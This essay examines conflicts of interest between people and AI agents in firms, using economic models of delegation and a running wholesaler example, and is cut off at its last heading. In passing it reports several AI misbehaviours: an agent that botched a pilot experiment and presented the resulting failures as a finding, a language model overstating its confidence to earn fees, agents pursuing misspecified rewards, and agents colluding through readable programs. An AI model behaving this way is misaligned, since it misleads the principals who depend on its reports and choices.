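# Conflicts of interest when people and AI agents share control of the economy

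## How economic control passes from people to AI agents in stages

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps toward a goal, with limited human direction. Firms have begun to give agents work that employees used to do, from writing software to managing a shop. Because firms hand over this work piece by piece, people and agents now make the same kinds of decisions, sometimes within one company. This can produce conflicts of interest, in which whoever controls a decision gains by acting against the party the decision should serve. Economists call that party the principal, who may be an owner, a client, or a software user.

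Most economic decisions come in chains. Restocking a warehouse, for example, means forecasting demand, picking a supplier, agreeing on a price, and then doing it all again next week. An economic process is a repeated chain of decisions that allocates money, goods or work.

For example, a catering wholesaler might have two regional branches, a northern one run by a human manager and a southern one run by an AI agent that forecasts demand, orders stock and quotes prices. The branches buy from the same suppliers, sell to some of the same restaurant chains and share one annual budget. The owner is the principal of both the manager and the agent. An operations director is the agent's operator, meaning the person or firm that configures, instructs and can overrule it. In a smaller firm, the owner might also be the operator.

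### The powers that make up control

Controlling a process involves five powers: setting the goal, choosing the action, approving it, overruling it and answering for it. The owner of a corner shop may hold all five, but in the southern branch the owner, the director and the agent share them. The owner sets the goal of filling 95% of customers' orders at the lowest cost. The agent chooses to buy 400 cases of olive oil from a particular supplier. Orders above $20,000 need the director's approval, and the director can also cancel an order the agent has already placed. Such a cancellation is an override, a human decision that replaces an agent's decision in a particular case. If the oil can't be sold, the owner still has to pay for it.

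In *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, Yang and Zhai (2025) distinguish autonomy as a capability from autonomy as a right. The southern agent's skill at picking suppliers is a capability, but someone has to grant it the right to spend the owner's money. They argue that whoever grants this right implicitly accepts accountability for the consequences. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) likewise focus on who holds the rights to act, the duty to verify and the ability to override, rather than on how much AI a firm uses.

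A shop in San Francisco shows how an AI agent can make management decisions while people keep the power to approve them. Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, chose an agent named Luna to manage its Andon Market. Luna runs on the Claude models of the AI developer Anthropic. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the agent issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The headline therefore overstates the agent's role in the firing.

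A process is human-run when people make the decisions that matter, even if software assists them. It is agent-run when an agent makes those decisions and people at most set goals or review results. In a mixed process, an agent might draft every order and a person sign each one. Automation alone does not make a process agent-run. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of trading algorithms on financial exchanges, which operate at great scale but rigidly execute strategies that people programmed. The firms still make the decisions. Similarly, a northern manager who sets reorder points with a spreadsheet formula still runs the northern branch.

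A person may formally hold a power without exercising it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favor, so the option's merits cannot explain why the analysts went with it 86% of the time. Such judgment calls often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily wrong to go along, and doing a statistical analysis is quite different from approving a purchase order. Still, if the wholesaler's director signs whatever the southern agent proposes, the director's approval is a formality and the agent effectively runs the branch.

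### What agents run in late 2026

The most detailed figures on divided control come from software work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, labelled each one as planning or execution, and attributed it to the person or the agent. Planning covers the aim of the work, the approach and the test for when it is finished, while execution covers details such as the choice of files, code and commands. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

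Each instruction set off around ten actions by the agent, and sometimes more than a hundred. When the agent also made over 80% of the planning decisions, each instruction set off about 16 actions. People who knew the subject well delegated more, with an expert's instruction triggering about 12 actions and a novice's about five. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Nobody steers the agent step by step in such use, so the 70% figure for people's share of planning is probably too high for activity overall.

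In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the share of research that AI performs separately from the quality of human oversight. The two need separate measurements because a person may be able to stop a project that an agent leads. An AI developer is an unusual employer, with better access to agents and more staff who understand them than a wholesaler will have.

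Giving an agent control of an entire business is still experimental, and the results are mixed. Andon Labs gave an agent named Mona a lease, a budget and full operational authority over a café in Stockholm, and an early report, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), was positive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an SFGate account of the San Francisco shop, which had no customers and was losing money fast. It also describes an earlier vending machine run by an agent, which went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked the agent into giving away all the stock. Luna, the AI store manager that fired a worker, had lost track of the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder before acting on it, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

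Two shops and a vending machine are weak evidence about commerce in general, but better evidence is hard to find. Gondauri and Batiashvili do not directly measure full delegation to agents, because the firm-level data they would need on delegated tasks, human overrides and the cost of model errors do not yet exist worldwide. Surveys of AI adoption cannot fill this gap, because a firm can use AI every day without delegating any decisions to it.

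### Why the change is gradual

Agents are good at some parts of a job and poor at others, which the management scholar Ethan Mollick calls jaggedness. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges that Anthropic's newest model almost matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but still does much worse than people at important parts of many tasks.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested how much of its own employees' work it could delegate to AI models. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) concluded in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could "not yet" automate Epoch. The two leading models met 65% of the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that such a score still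 means a failed task. To illustrate this, they describe a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set their output allowance so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models.

Epoch published a further test in November, with newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. In the October results, models did worse at open-ended work that calls for judgment than at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, which suggests where they fall short.

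A score of 65% does not mean that Epoch has handed over two thirds of its work, because a person must find and fix each mistake until a model does a task well enough. The employer can then hand over the whole task. One task has reached that point on Epoch's test. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A process made up of many tasks therefore passes to AI in jumps, as models become good enough at each task. The required quality also varies by employer. Epoch needs research it can publish, whereas a wholesaler might accept a mediocre reorder of paper napkins if the order costs almost nothing to prepare.

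People also underuse AI that could help them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as statistically independent of their own information. Unless those errors can be corrected, the best design usually sends each case to a human or the AI alone, rather than to a human with AI assistance. This supports running human and AI processes side by side. Participants in some pricing experiments are similarly reluctant to delegate.

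The radiologists were cautious, yet the analysts followed their agent 86% of the time. The order of work may explain the difference. A radiologist who has already formed a view receives the prediction as a second opinion, while the analysts had handed over the analysis and learned about its problems from the agent. If this is right, reluctance delays the first handover but does little to limit later ones.

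Even a firm that trusts its agent may have reason to give a person the last word. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by the economist Zhong in which several decision makers handle a yes-or-no choice in turn, and each may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. The best order depends on one score:

score = probability of correcting an error ÷ probability of introducing one

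Decision makers with higher scores should decide later. Suppose the wholesaler's director catches 60% of bad orders and spoils 5% of good ones, for a score of 12 (60 divided by 5), while the agent catches 50% and spoils 10%, for a score of 5. The director should go last. If the agent improves until it spoils only 2% of good orders, its score rises to 25 and it should go last instead. Hadfield and Koh think the final decision makers are likely to be human at present, but they don't consider this inevitable.

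The law also slows the handover, because legislators and courts developed the rules of property, contract and agency for human beings, and later for firms that humans register. A company must register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts. AI agents have no comparable system of identity. Hadfield and Koh consider tying each agent to a registered person or firm that is liable for everything the agent does. But few liability rules make people pay for conduct they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a principal is ordinarily liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. The limits of that authority are unclear when the instruction is "go make $1 million." Alternatively, lawmakers could make the agent a legal person, with its own assets that a court could seize. An agent can take over decisions well before it can be held liable for them. For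 now, a supplier that wants its money from the southern branch has to pursue the wholesaler.

### Three conflicts in one wholesaler

Suppose the operations director's bonus depends on southern sales, so the director instructs the agent to favor volume over margin. The agent works as instructed, sales rise, and the owner's profit falls. This is a conflict between the agent's operator, the director, and its principal, the owner. Yang and Zhai expect most agents to act as proxies for the people or groups they represent, which leaves open whom an agent represents when its operator and its principal want different things. Unlike ordinary job displacement, in which a worker loses work to a machine and the employer saves money, this conflict costs the employer money and may leave every employee in their job.

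An agent can work against the owner even when its operator is honest. Instructions, like contracts, are always incomplete, and Hadfield and Koh add that training leaves even the designers unsure what an agent is optimizing. An agent "gains" when a choice scores better on the objective it actually pursues. The southern agent, told to cut storage costs, might drop a slow-selling line of allergen-free stock that a hospital buys twice a year. The owner would have kept the line to keep the hospital as a customer, but nobody included that in the instructions. Unlike displacement, which can follow from successful delegation and harms the worker, this conflict between agent and principal arises when delegation fails, and it harms the person who chose to delegate.

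An experiment with real goods gives some reason to doubt that owners would notice poor service from their AI agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold on behalf of people, some using the stronger Claude Opus model and others the weaker Claude Haiku. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that participants with the weaker agents got worse prices, yet rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 among those with the stronger agents. Of 28 people who used both models in different runs, 11 preferred their run with the weaker one. The weaker agents were less able, and nothing suggests that they were disloyal. But people who cannot detect poor service will also have trouble detecting when someone has deliberately biased an agent against them.

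The last conflict is between two processes, one run by an agent and the other by a person. A supplier has 1,000 cases of tomatoes in a short season, and each branch wants 700. The southern agent can reserve its share at three in the morning, so the northern manager learns to order more than the branch needs. The branches also bid against each other to supply the same restaurant chain, and both argue for a larger part of next year's budget. Each may meet its own targets while the owner pays for surplus stock and lost margin. Lee and colleagues expect such conflicts wherever agents with separate objectives compete for limited resources, and they warn that agents acting for well-resourced users could monopolize whatever is scarce. Human managers have always fought over stock and budgets too, but an agent works at a different speed and may respond to different incentives. Displacing the northern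 manager would end this conflict, because it exists only while both branches operate. Some researchers argue, however, that people lose influence over time in such contests even when nobody decides to remove them.

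## Models of delegation: where the conflicts come from

The southern agent dropped the hospital's allergen-free stock because its instructions had a gap. Economists have long studied the same problem between people. Ideally, an owner who hires a manager would sign a complete contingent contract, which sets the manager's reward for every action in every possible circumstance. The manager would then earn the most by doing exactly what the owner wants.

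Nobody can write a contract that covers every circumstance. The parties cannot foresee them all, agreeing on terms for those they do foresee takes time, and courts cannot check some of the facts that a good contract would depend on. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) find similar gaps in reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behavior during training. Designers also overlook cases or decide that covering them would take too much effort, and known training methods cannot instill some goals. The paper therefore describes misspecified rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

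An employee has private interests, such as an easier day or a bigger bonus, whereas a designer chooses an AI agent's goal. A conflict of interest can still arise if training gives the agent a goal that differs from the designer's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such agents "weakly strategic." They need not plot or resist correction for the conflict to arise.

People fill gaps in their instructions from law and custom. A worker who earns money for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase in the way, because everyone understands that breaking things has consequences. A robot rewarded the same way will knock the vase over. This example fits the AI of 2018 better than it fits agents built on language models, which have learned most of the relevant customs from human writing. Such an agent will probably avoid the vase, but it is less likely to guess facts specific to one firm,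 such as how much the wholesaler's owner values the hospital's business.

Stronger incentives can make the gap matter more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. The wholesaler can measure the southern branch's costs and the share of orders it fills, but not its customers' goodwill. The more weight the owner puts on costs, the more goodwill the agent will sacrifice to cut costs.

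Even when the principal chooses a good goal, it cannot see much of what the agent does. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a principal who sees only the finished work, while the agent privately chooses an AI model and a budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. Suppose the agent pays for its own computing and keeps 25% of the value it produces. It will stop once another dollar of computing adds less than $4 of value, although the two parties together would gain from any dollar that adds more than $1. Paying the agent for each token removes this reason to stop early, but encourages it to use more tokens than the job needs.

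The agent may also know better than the principal whether it can do the job. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that earns a fee when a user delegates to it and chooses how much confidence to report. To test this, the researchers told a language model its true chance of being right. In situations where the theory predicts that an agent will always claim high confidence, the language model did so about 72% of the time when its true chance was low.

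### When several principals delegate

These models have one principal and one agent, but agents in a market also deal with each other. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies several principals who each delegate to an agent. Only the agents act in a delegation game, but their actions have two sets of payoffs, one reflecting the agents' goals (the agents' game) and one reflecting what the principals want (the principals' game).

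Delegation can go wrong in two ways. In a control failure, an agent does not act on its principal's preferences. In a cooperation failure, each agent serves its own principal, but together the agents produce a result that is worse for those principals than another they could have reached.

Two self-driving cars illustrate the difference. Each can take a motorway (route A) or a beachfront road (route B). Route A is worth 6 and route B 2, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers the value for each car by 3 on route A or by 2 on route B.

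| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes A | 3 and 3 | 6 and 2 |
| First car takes B | 2 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

Suppose the passengers value the routes exactly as their cars do. If the second car takes A, the first gets 3 from A and 2 from B. If the second takes B, the first gets 6 from A and nothing from B. Route A is better either way, and the same holds for the second car, so both take A. Each passenger then gets only 3, even though both cars obeyed perfectly. If the cars had instead taken different routes and alternated who got A, each passenger would have averaged 4 over many trips.

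Sourbut and colleagues define welfare as the average payoff, w = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n. Maximal welfare is the highest average that any outcome offers, here 4. Ideal welfare is the average if everyone could have their favorite outcome at once, here 6, which is out of reach because the cars cannot both have route A to themselves. The principals' welfare regret is their maximal welfare minus what they actually get:

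welfare regret = 4 − 3 = 1

### Measuring control and cooperation

Control depends on whether an agent wants what its principal wants, and on whether it is any good at getting it. The measure of the former is individual alignment. To make payoffs comparable, Sourbut and colleagues first rescale them by subtracting a central value and dividing by their overall size. Then

individual alignment: IA = 1 − ½ × m(û − u)

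where û stands for the principal's rescaled payoffs, u for the agent's, and m for the size of the difference between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. Suppose the first passenger would rather see the beach, and values route B as the car values route A and the reverse, penalties included. With the mean as the central value and ordinary Euclidean length as the size, which are the choices in the paper's experiments, the car's alignment with this passenger is about 0.18.

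Individual capability measures how well an agent pursues its goal, whatever that goal is, given what the others do:

individual capability: IC = (payoff achieved − worst available) ÷ (best available − worst available)

If the second car is on route A, the first can get 3 or 2. Taking A scores 1, taking B scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.5.

Cooperation has its own versions of both. Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total:

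collective alignment: CA = 1 − weighted average of m(μ − uᵢ)

Here μ is the group's combined payoffs, rescaled in the same way, with more weight given to agents with stronger preferences. If all agents want the same thing, the score is 1. The two cars score about 0.35, because both prefer to avoid crowding onto the beachfront but each wants the motorway to itself.

Collective capability measures how far agents overcome such differences. It uses the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own action. For individually perfect agents,

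collective capability: CC = (welfare achieved − W₀) ÷ (M − W₀)

where W₀ is the agents' welfare in the worst equilibrium and M is their maximal welfare. Cars that both take route A score (3 − 3) ÷ (4 − 3) = 0, and cars that take turns score 1. It makes no difference whether they manage this through a promise, a traffic app or a law.

The main theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' welfare regret:

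regret ≤ (4K ÷ n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(W₀ − Wₑ) + (1 − CC)(M − W₀)] + R

The first term is the loss from misaligned agents, weighted by the strength m̂ of each principal's preferences. W₀ − Wₑ is the loss from individual mistakes, where Wₑ is the worst equilibrium welfare when agents make them. The next term is the loss from failing to cooperate. K is a constant that depends on how one measures size, and r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. The remainder R is zero if that conversion is the same for every pair or if all the agents want the same thing. For the obedient cars, every term is zero except the cooperation term, which is (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1, exactly their regret. A companion result shows that when collective alignment is low, the gap between maximal and ideal welfare can be wide, and even perfect cooperation cannot close it.

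Perfect control of each agent guarantees little about how well the principals do. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable, yet in the only equilibrium the principals lose almost everything they could have had. This can happen even when collective alignment is close to 1. In other games, the agents could reach the ideal outcome, but tiny individual mistakes compound and leave them near the worst one. Agents that cooperate perfectly may also weigh their principals' interests in the wrong proportions. The principals' total welfare might then fall short of the maximum, even though none of them could gain without another losing.

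In simulations, the researchers varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each at every step. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in small games. The pattern held in games of up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theorem's upper bound became looser. The simulations support the mathematics, but they used random payoff tables rather than real markets, so they cannot show which failure is most common in business.

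Alignment also proved much easier to estimate from limited data than capability. An observer can judge alignment by comparing how the principal and the agent value the outcomes that occurred, but judging capability requires knowing what a better agent would have achieved. The wholesaler's owner can check whether the southern agent ranks suppliers sensibly, but never sees the deals that agent failed to make. The people with weaker agents in Anthropic's Project Deal had the same difficulty.

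### Where people keep some of the control

Sourbut and colleagues assume that each principal has exactly one agent and delegates fully to it. They leave other arrangements to future work, but a mixed economy has many of them. The wholesaler's owner, for example, delegates to both a human manager and an AI agent, and the operations director can overrule the AI agent. When people can overrule a subordinate, the subordinate's best action depends partly on what those people are likely to cancel.

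Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe one consequence, from a model by the economists Aghion and Tirole. If a boss has both the right to overrule a subordinate and the information to do it well, the subordinate has less reason to investigate the options, since the boss may discard the result. A northern manager, for example, might stop looking for new suppliers. A boss can therefore sometimes get better work by staying uninformed. Whether an AI agent would react as the subordinate does is speculative.

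Agents can also delegate. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) considers language models that act as principals and assign work to other models. If the southern agent hands supplier research to a second agent, the owner's wishes pass through two sets of incomplete instructions and may be lost in either.

The two branches fight over tomatoes because their owner gave each its own branch target, and neither target matches what the owner wants. If both pursued the company's total profit, their preferences would be identical and they would only need to coordinate. In the model, their rivalry is a control failure rather than a failure of separate principals to cooperate, because both branches serve one owner. The economics of property rights suggests rewarding the agent as if it owned the whole business, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare to selling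 the firm to the agent. The drawback is that each branch's own work then has less effect on its score.

### Why an owner might choose a different goal for the agent

Rival firms have no common owner to set a common goal. An owner may even gain by giving an agent a goal that differs from the owner's own, which is called strategic delegation.

The idea goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which considers a house worth $20,000 to its buyer. The seller has little reason to believe a buyer who refuses to go above $16,000. But suppose the buyer is an agent whose board has authorized no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. An agent's own incentives can also be useful. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more credibly than the driver it represents, because it has a reputation to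 protect in later cases. But if both sides commit to incompatible prices, no sale takes place.

Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, applies this to competition. A newcomer is deciding whether to enter a market that one firm controls. After entry, the established firm earns more by tolerating the newcomer than by fighting it, so a profit-maximizing firm cannot credibly threaten a price war. If the firm's managers are known to prefer a fight, the newcomer stays out, and the firm keeps the monopoly profit it would have lost if its managers maximized profit.

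What happens when both sides do this? Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, study two firms whose owners care only about profit but can also reward their managers for sales:

manager's reward = α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

If α is 1, only profit counts. If α is lower, the manager acts as if each unit cost α times its true cost, because costs enter the formula only through profit.

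Suppose two wholesalers sell identical olive oil. Each decides how much to sell, the price is 100 minus the total they sell, and each unit costs 40. A manager who treats the unit cost as k and expects the rival to sell q does best by selling (100 − k − q) ÷ 2. The more a manager expects the rival to sell, the less that manager wants to sell.

If both managers maximize profit, each treats the cost as 40 (k = 40) and sells 20 units at a price of 60. Each firm makes 20 per unit, for a profit of 400. If the first owner sets α at 0.625, the first manager treats the cost as 25 and sells 30 units. The second firm cuts its sales to 15, and the price falls to 55. The first owner earns 15 × 30 = 450 and the second 15 × 15 = 225. But the second owner can reward sales too. In equilibrium both owners set α at 0.7, both managers treat the cost as 28, and each firm sells 24 units at a price of 52.

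| Owners' instructions | Output | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reward profit only | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 |
| First owner also rewards sales | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 and 225 |
| Both owners also reward sales | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 and 288 |

Both owners would prefer to return to earning 400 each, but neither can do it alone, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma. An owner who went back to rewarding only profit while the rival kept α at 0.7 would earn 256 instead of 288.

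Buyers, however, get more oil at a lower price. Their surplus, the difference between what the oil is worth to them and what they pay, rises from 800 to 1,152. That gain of 352 exceeds the owners' combined loss of 224, so a conflict between owners need not harm the public. The welfare measures above miss this gain because they count only the principals. The two owners would do best together if each sold 15 at a price of 70 and earned 450. Agents that achieved this would be running a cartel, but they would still score perfectly on collective capability.

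The result reverses if firms sell differentiated products and compete by setting prices. Fershtman and Judd find that owners then penalize sales to make their managers less aggressive, because a firm that raises its price encourages its rival to do the same. Suppose each firm sells 100 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price, again at a unit cost of 40. Delegation raises the equilibrium price from 60 to about 61.80 and each firm's profit from 800 to about 833. The owners gain and the buyers lose, even if the firms make no agreement and their pricing algorithms don't learn to collude. Whether the public should welcome strategic delegation therefore depends on how the firms compete.

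The distortion also depends on the number of firms. A monopolist has no rival to influence, and the distortion disappears in a market with very many firms. Uncertainty about the two firms' separate costs weakens it too, because a manager with distorted incentives responds poorly to unexpected costs. Strategic delegation is therefore mainly a concern where a few large rivals watch each other closely.

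### How AI changes the choice of goal

An owner can adjust a human manager's pay, or look for someone with a combative temperament, but cannot design the manager's preferences. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents' preferences are in principle more flexible. An owner could, for example, reward an agent for beating a particular rival as well as for sales. Hadfield and Koh describe a "preference selection game" in which people choose goals for their agents, and the agents then bargain. Each person wants an agent that is less desperate to reach a deal than the other side's, which could lead to a race to the bottom in which worthwhile deals collapse.

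In practice, getting an AI agent to adopt a goal is harder than typing the goal into a prompt. Hadfield and Koh cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences that people can steer. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that developers train general-purpose assistants for objectives that make them poor negotiators. Someone who bargains well for a client withholds some information, keeps to a limit and walks away from a bad deal. The researchers further train a small language model (4 billion parameters) in these skills to test whether the skills require a much larger model.

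People can also gain by giving false information to simpler software that acts for them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who enter information, such as their costs, into learning agents that then compete on their behalf. These agents minimize regret, meaning that over time each does about as well as it could have done with any single fixed action. In the two-firm quantity game, users gain by understating costs to their own agent, because that agent then sells more and the rival's agent learns to sell less.

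The calculation is the same as for sales rewards. In the olive oil market, an owner who enters a cost of 25 instead of 40 earns 450 if the rival enters its true cost of 40. If both owners misreport, each enters 28 and earns 288. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in such markets misreporting never reduces total output or raises the price. A firm with much lower costs than its rival, however, can sometimes raise its profit by understating its costs so much that it drives the rival out.

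The effect of misreporting varies with the game. In one example, it leaves both users better off. In games similar to matching pennies, each user is tempted to misreport, but in equilibrium both earn what they would have earned by reporting honestly. Auctions reverse the usual incentives. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and a person does best to bid honestly, users gain by misreporting to their agents. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid less than the item is worth to them, users do best to tell their agents the truth.

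### Whether the rival must see the goal

The first olive oil owner earns 450 only because the rival cuts back from 20 units to 15. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's incentives, or learn them over time. Without that knowledge, the first owner can lose this advantage. Once the rival has cut back to 15, the first owner would earn about 506 by selling 22.5 units instead of 30. If the instructions are secret, the owner can tell the manager to do that. A rival who expects this has no reason to cut back so far, and both firms return to selling 20 units.

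Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, shows that secret contracts cannot commit anyone under standard conditions, but those conditions rarely hold in full. Terms that an owner adds for ordinary reasons, such as motivating a manager or sharing risk, may also make the manager's behavior predictable to rivals. *Unobserved Delegation* likewise finds that hidden delegation can help, depending on whether the principal gives incentives or direct instructions, whether the parties meet repeatedly, and how likely the rival is to find out.

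Learning agents offer another way around secrecy. In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, the rival's agent never sees the false cost, but it adjusts to the 30 units that reach the market each period. This works only if the owner leaves the false cost in place. Owners seldom renegotiate a manager's contract, whereas an operator can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute. The flexibility that makes AI goals easy to choose also makes them less convincing as commitments. A human manager at the rival firm who knows how quickly the instructions could change might sensibly refuse to cut output.

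AI agents could instead prove what they will do by showing their code. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that computer systems could be much better than people at showing how they work and making conditional promises. The extreme case is program equilibrium, an idea from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other's. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, mutual cooperation is stable even if the players meet just once. Such programs could help two cars take turns on the motorway, but they could also help two wholesalers fix the price of olive oil.

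Strategic delegation also makes a self-serving instruction harder to recognize. The operations director whose bonus depends on southern sales tells the agent to favor volume, but an owner might give the same instruction to make a rival sell less. In the olive oil market, if the agent treats the cost as 25, the director's bonus goes up whether or not the rival cuts back, while the owner's profit depends on the rival's response. If the rival cuts back to 15 units, the owner's profit rises from 400 to 450. If the rival keeps selling 20, the agent sells 27.5, the price drops to 52.50 and the owner's profit falls to about 344.

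## How operators turn agents to their own ends

When the operations director tells the southern agent to favor volume over margin, the instruction is in writing, so the owner can read it and ask what it is for. An operator may also turn an agent against its principal in ways that are harder to spot, by deciding what data the agent works from, how the firm judges its results, which agent the firm uses and when a person steps in.

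### How a manager can protect a bonus or a branch

An operator can give an agent a goal without revealing the real aim behind it. Suppose the director earns a bonus of 1% of southern sales. The branch buys canned tomatoes at $40 a case and sells 1,000 cases a month at $50. The director tells the agent to "grow the branch" without mentioning prices, and the agent cuts the price to $45 and sells 1,500 cases. Monthly sales rise from $50,000 to $67,500, which raises the director's bonus from $500 to $675, but profit before the bonus falls from $10,000 to $7,500. After paying the larger bonus, the owner earns $2,675 less each month.

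A manager can keep control of a branch by choosing the data and the measure of success used to judge an agent. Suppose the owner will hand the northern branch to an agent if it beats the branch's manager in a trial that the manager sets up. The manager could leave telephone orders out of the sales records, so that the agent buys too little stock. Even with complete records, the choice of measure can decide the result. Say each filled order earns $300 before running costs. The manager fills 980 of 1,000 orders with running costs of $100,000, and the agent fills 950 with running costs of $80,000. If the owner sees only the share of orders filled, the manager will keep the branch, even though the agent would leave the owner with $205,000 instead of $194,000.

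An operator who doesn't want to give a questionable instruction can look for an agent that will do the questionable thing without being told. People already do this with human agents. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants chose someone to decide how much of their money to give away. They tended to choose the agents who gave least. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) let people choose agents based on the agents' past reports in a game that rewards lying. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

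Once the agent is running, the operator can overrule it selectively. In a hypothetical case, the southern agent misprices 20 quotes a month. Ten are too high and lose the customer, and ten are so low that the branch sells at a loss. A director with a sales bonus corrects the high quotes and lets the low ones stand. Each correction is right, so an auditor who reviews only the overrides will find nothing wrong. To find the owner's loss, the auditor would also have to check the ten low quotes that the director left alone. Managers also overrule pricing software for honest reasons, so a lopsided pattern of overrides justifies questions but doesn't prove self-dealing.

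If profits fall, the director can blame the agent, which set the price. Under Yang and Zhai's principle that whoever grants autonomy accepts accountability, the director would still have to answer for the result, but the owner has to find out what the director did. Blaming the agent may work less well against outsiders. Air Canada eventually had to honor a nonexistent refund policy that its customer chatbot had promised, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* A customer in such a case needs to show only what the chatbot promised. It is harder for the wholesaler's owner to work out whether the agent misjudged the market or did what the director hoped it would.

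### Experiments on delegated dishonesty

Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments to test whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the main task, a standard test of honesty, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

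The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to do it. The method of instruction made a large difference:

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Typed in each result | 95% |
| Program following rules | Chose a number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
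| Program trained on examples | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
| Program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, those assigned to a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty rates were about the same as those in the table.

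The 15% figure depends partly on how the researchers counted. They counted people as honest only if they chose the accuracy end of the seven-setting dial, so someone who left it in the middle counted as a partial cheat. The result held when the researchers changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit," so confusion about the word "accuracy" is unlikely to explain it.

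The stakes were also tiny, since the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents. People might behave better when they could harm an employer they know, or worse when a large bonus is at stake. But earlier research has linked behavior in the die-roll task to fare dodging and deceptive sales practices, so it probably reflects conduct outside the laboratory to some degree. The task also resembles the director's position in that the person who reports the number profits from it at someone else's expense.

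### Why a vague goal makes cheating easier

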